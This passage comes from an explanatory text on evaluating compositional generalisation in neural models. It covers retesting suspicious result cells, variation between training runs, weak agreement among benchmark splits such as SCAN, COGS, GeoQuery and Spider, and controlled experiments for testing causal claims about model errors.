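Choosing a few cells before looking at the results avoids much of this problem. An analyst who expects trouble with pronouns in three-fact questions can name that cell in advance and test it at the ordinary threshold. For gaps that nobody predicted, the analyst can write new questions for the suspicious cells and test only those. If three false alarms are retested at the 5% threshold, only 0.15 of them will appear significant again on average. The new questions also give a fairer estimate of each gap, because chance usually exaggerates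 the gaps in the cells that looked worst the first time.

The new questions must be analysed separately from the old ones. Another part of Debnath and Roy Choudhury's study shows why. They tried many versions of a program that searches for good robot bodies and picked one from a first screen of ten runs. With 48 runs and the smaller of two search budgets, it seemed to beat six of seven rival methods. After correction for the number of versions tried, only its lead over the weakest rival remained significant at both budgets. The paper acknowledges that the 48 runs were not an independent replication, because they included 24 earlier ones.

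Testing a trained model on new questions can confirm that it has a gap, but not that the same training data would produce the gap again. When Moisio and colleagues trained small networks on one of their varied data sets, accuracy on the held-out phrases averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 18 points across runs that differed only in their random starting point. A claim about a training method therefore needs evidence from several training runs.

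### Do tests of the same ability agree?

Two tests of the same ability should rank models in about the same order. Sun and colleagues checked this with six kinds of model and 18 ways of splitting four data sets into training and test questions. Two of the data sets were synthetic (SCAN and COGS), and the other two were written by people (GeoQuery and Spider).

The average rank correlation between two splits was 0.22, which means they agreed on the order of about 61% of model pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a correlation of at least 0.7. Repeated training runs on the same split had an average correlation of 0.76, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the disagreement.

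Two models can score about the same on one test of new combinations and very differently on another. On the COGS test, T5 scored 83% and BART, another pretrained model, scored 79%. On the SCAN test with the held-out verb "jump", T5 scored 95% and BART 0.4%.

Tests that used the same kind of split didn't agree much better. The average correlation was 0.32 for the same kind of split on different data, and 0.38 for different kinds of split on the same data. Each correlation is rough because it is based on only six kinds of model, but the low average across 153 pairs of tests is hard to dismiss.

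*Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity, a concept from psychology, as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. One sign of it is convergent validity, or agreement with other tests of similar things. The results from Sun and colleagues suggest poor convergent validity among tests of compositional generalisation. Some of the tests may not measure this ability well, or the term may cover several separate abilities. In either case, a model's score on one test doesn't establish how well it combines familiar elements in general.

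Moisio and colleagues argue that researchers can't fix this by removing everything except compositional structure from a data set, because that structure always comes with other properties. Even the required order of an answer's parts can matter. In one type of question from SLOG, the networks had to write a question mark once, in the right place. They wrote it more than once in 63% of their answers when the parts followed the word order of the sentence, but in only 18% when the parts came in another, logically equivalent order. Moisio and colleagues recommend measuring the effects of such properties and controlling for them when comparing models.

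Results from synthetic tests may not carry over to natural text. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, agreement was much higher between the two human-written data sets (0.54) than between synthetic and human-written ones (0.19). Results on the Dyna-bAbI stories and SQuAD had a correlation of 0.92, but this was partly because pretrained models did better on both tests.

A synthetic test can indicate fairly well which models are stronger overall, but it may not show which errors they will make on real questions. The best check is to repeat the breakdown on questions that people wrote, even though each cell will contain fewer questions and the labels will be less certain.

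### From where the errors are to what causes them

A breakdown can suggest causes, but each causal claim needs an experiment that changes the supposed cause and keeps everything else the same:

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The model lacked a fact. | Add the fact to the prompt and ask the question again. |
| The model ignored a fact in the prompt. | Alter the fact and see whether the answer changes to match. |
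| The combination was missing from training. | Train one copy with examples of the combination, and another with as many extra examples of familiar kinds. |
| Extra hops make a question harder. | Ask about successive links in one chain, with the same text and the same decoy facts. |
| The model can't combine the facts in a single pass. | Let the same model write out its steps on the same questions. |
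| The model stored a fact in a form it can't reuse. | Replace the internal state at the bridge and see whether the answer improves. |

In Jabbar and colleagues' version of COGS, the name "Paula" appeared in training only on its own, paired with its logical formula. The network still got 92% of sentences right when Paula was the subject. The researchers suspected that it recognised Paula as a name because its formula looked like those of other names. When they gave Paula a formula shaped like a verb's and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 3%.

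A second experiment was less well controlled. Jabbar and colleagues removed every training sentence that had a name as its subject, and accuracy on such sentences fell from 92% to 22%. This also made the training set smaller, so they trained the network for twice as many passes to compensate. The missing sentences probably caused most of the drop, but the smaller training set and the extra passes may also have contributed.

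They also tested the idea in the opposite direction by adding training examples in which phrases beginning with "beside" described the subject. This improved accuracy on other phrases in that role, such as "on the table".

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the missing examples caused the low scores. Moisio and colleagues deny that the original test was unfair and reply that the experiments show only that the original test was harder than the test with names. This dispute is about what a network should be able to infer from its training data, and measuring accuracy cannot settle it.
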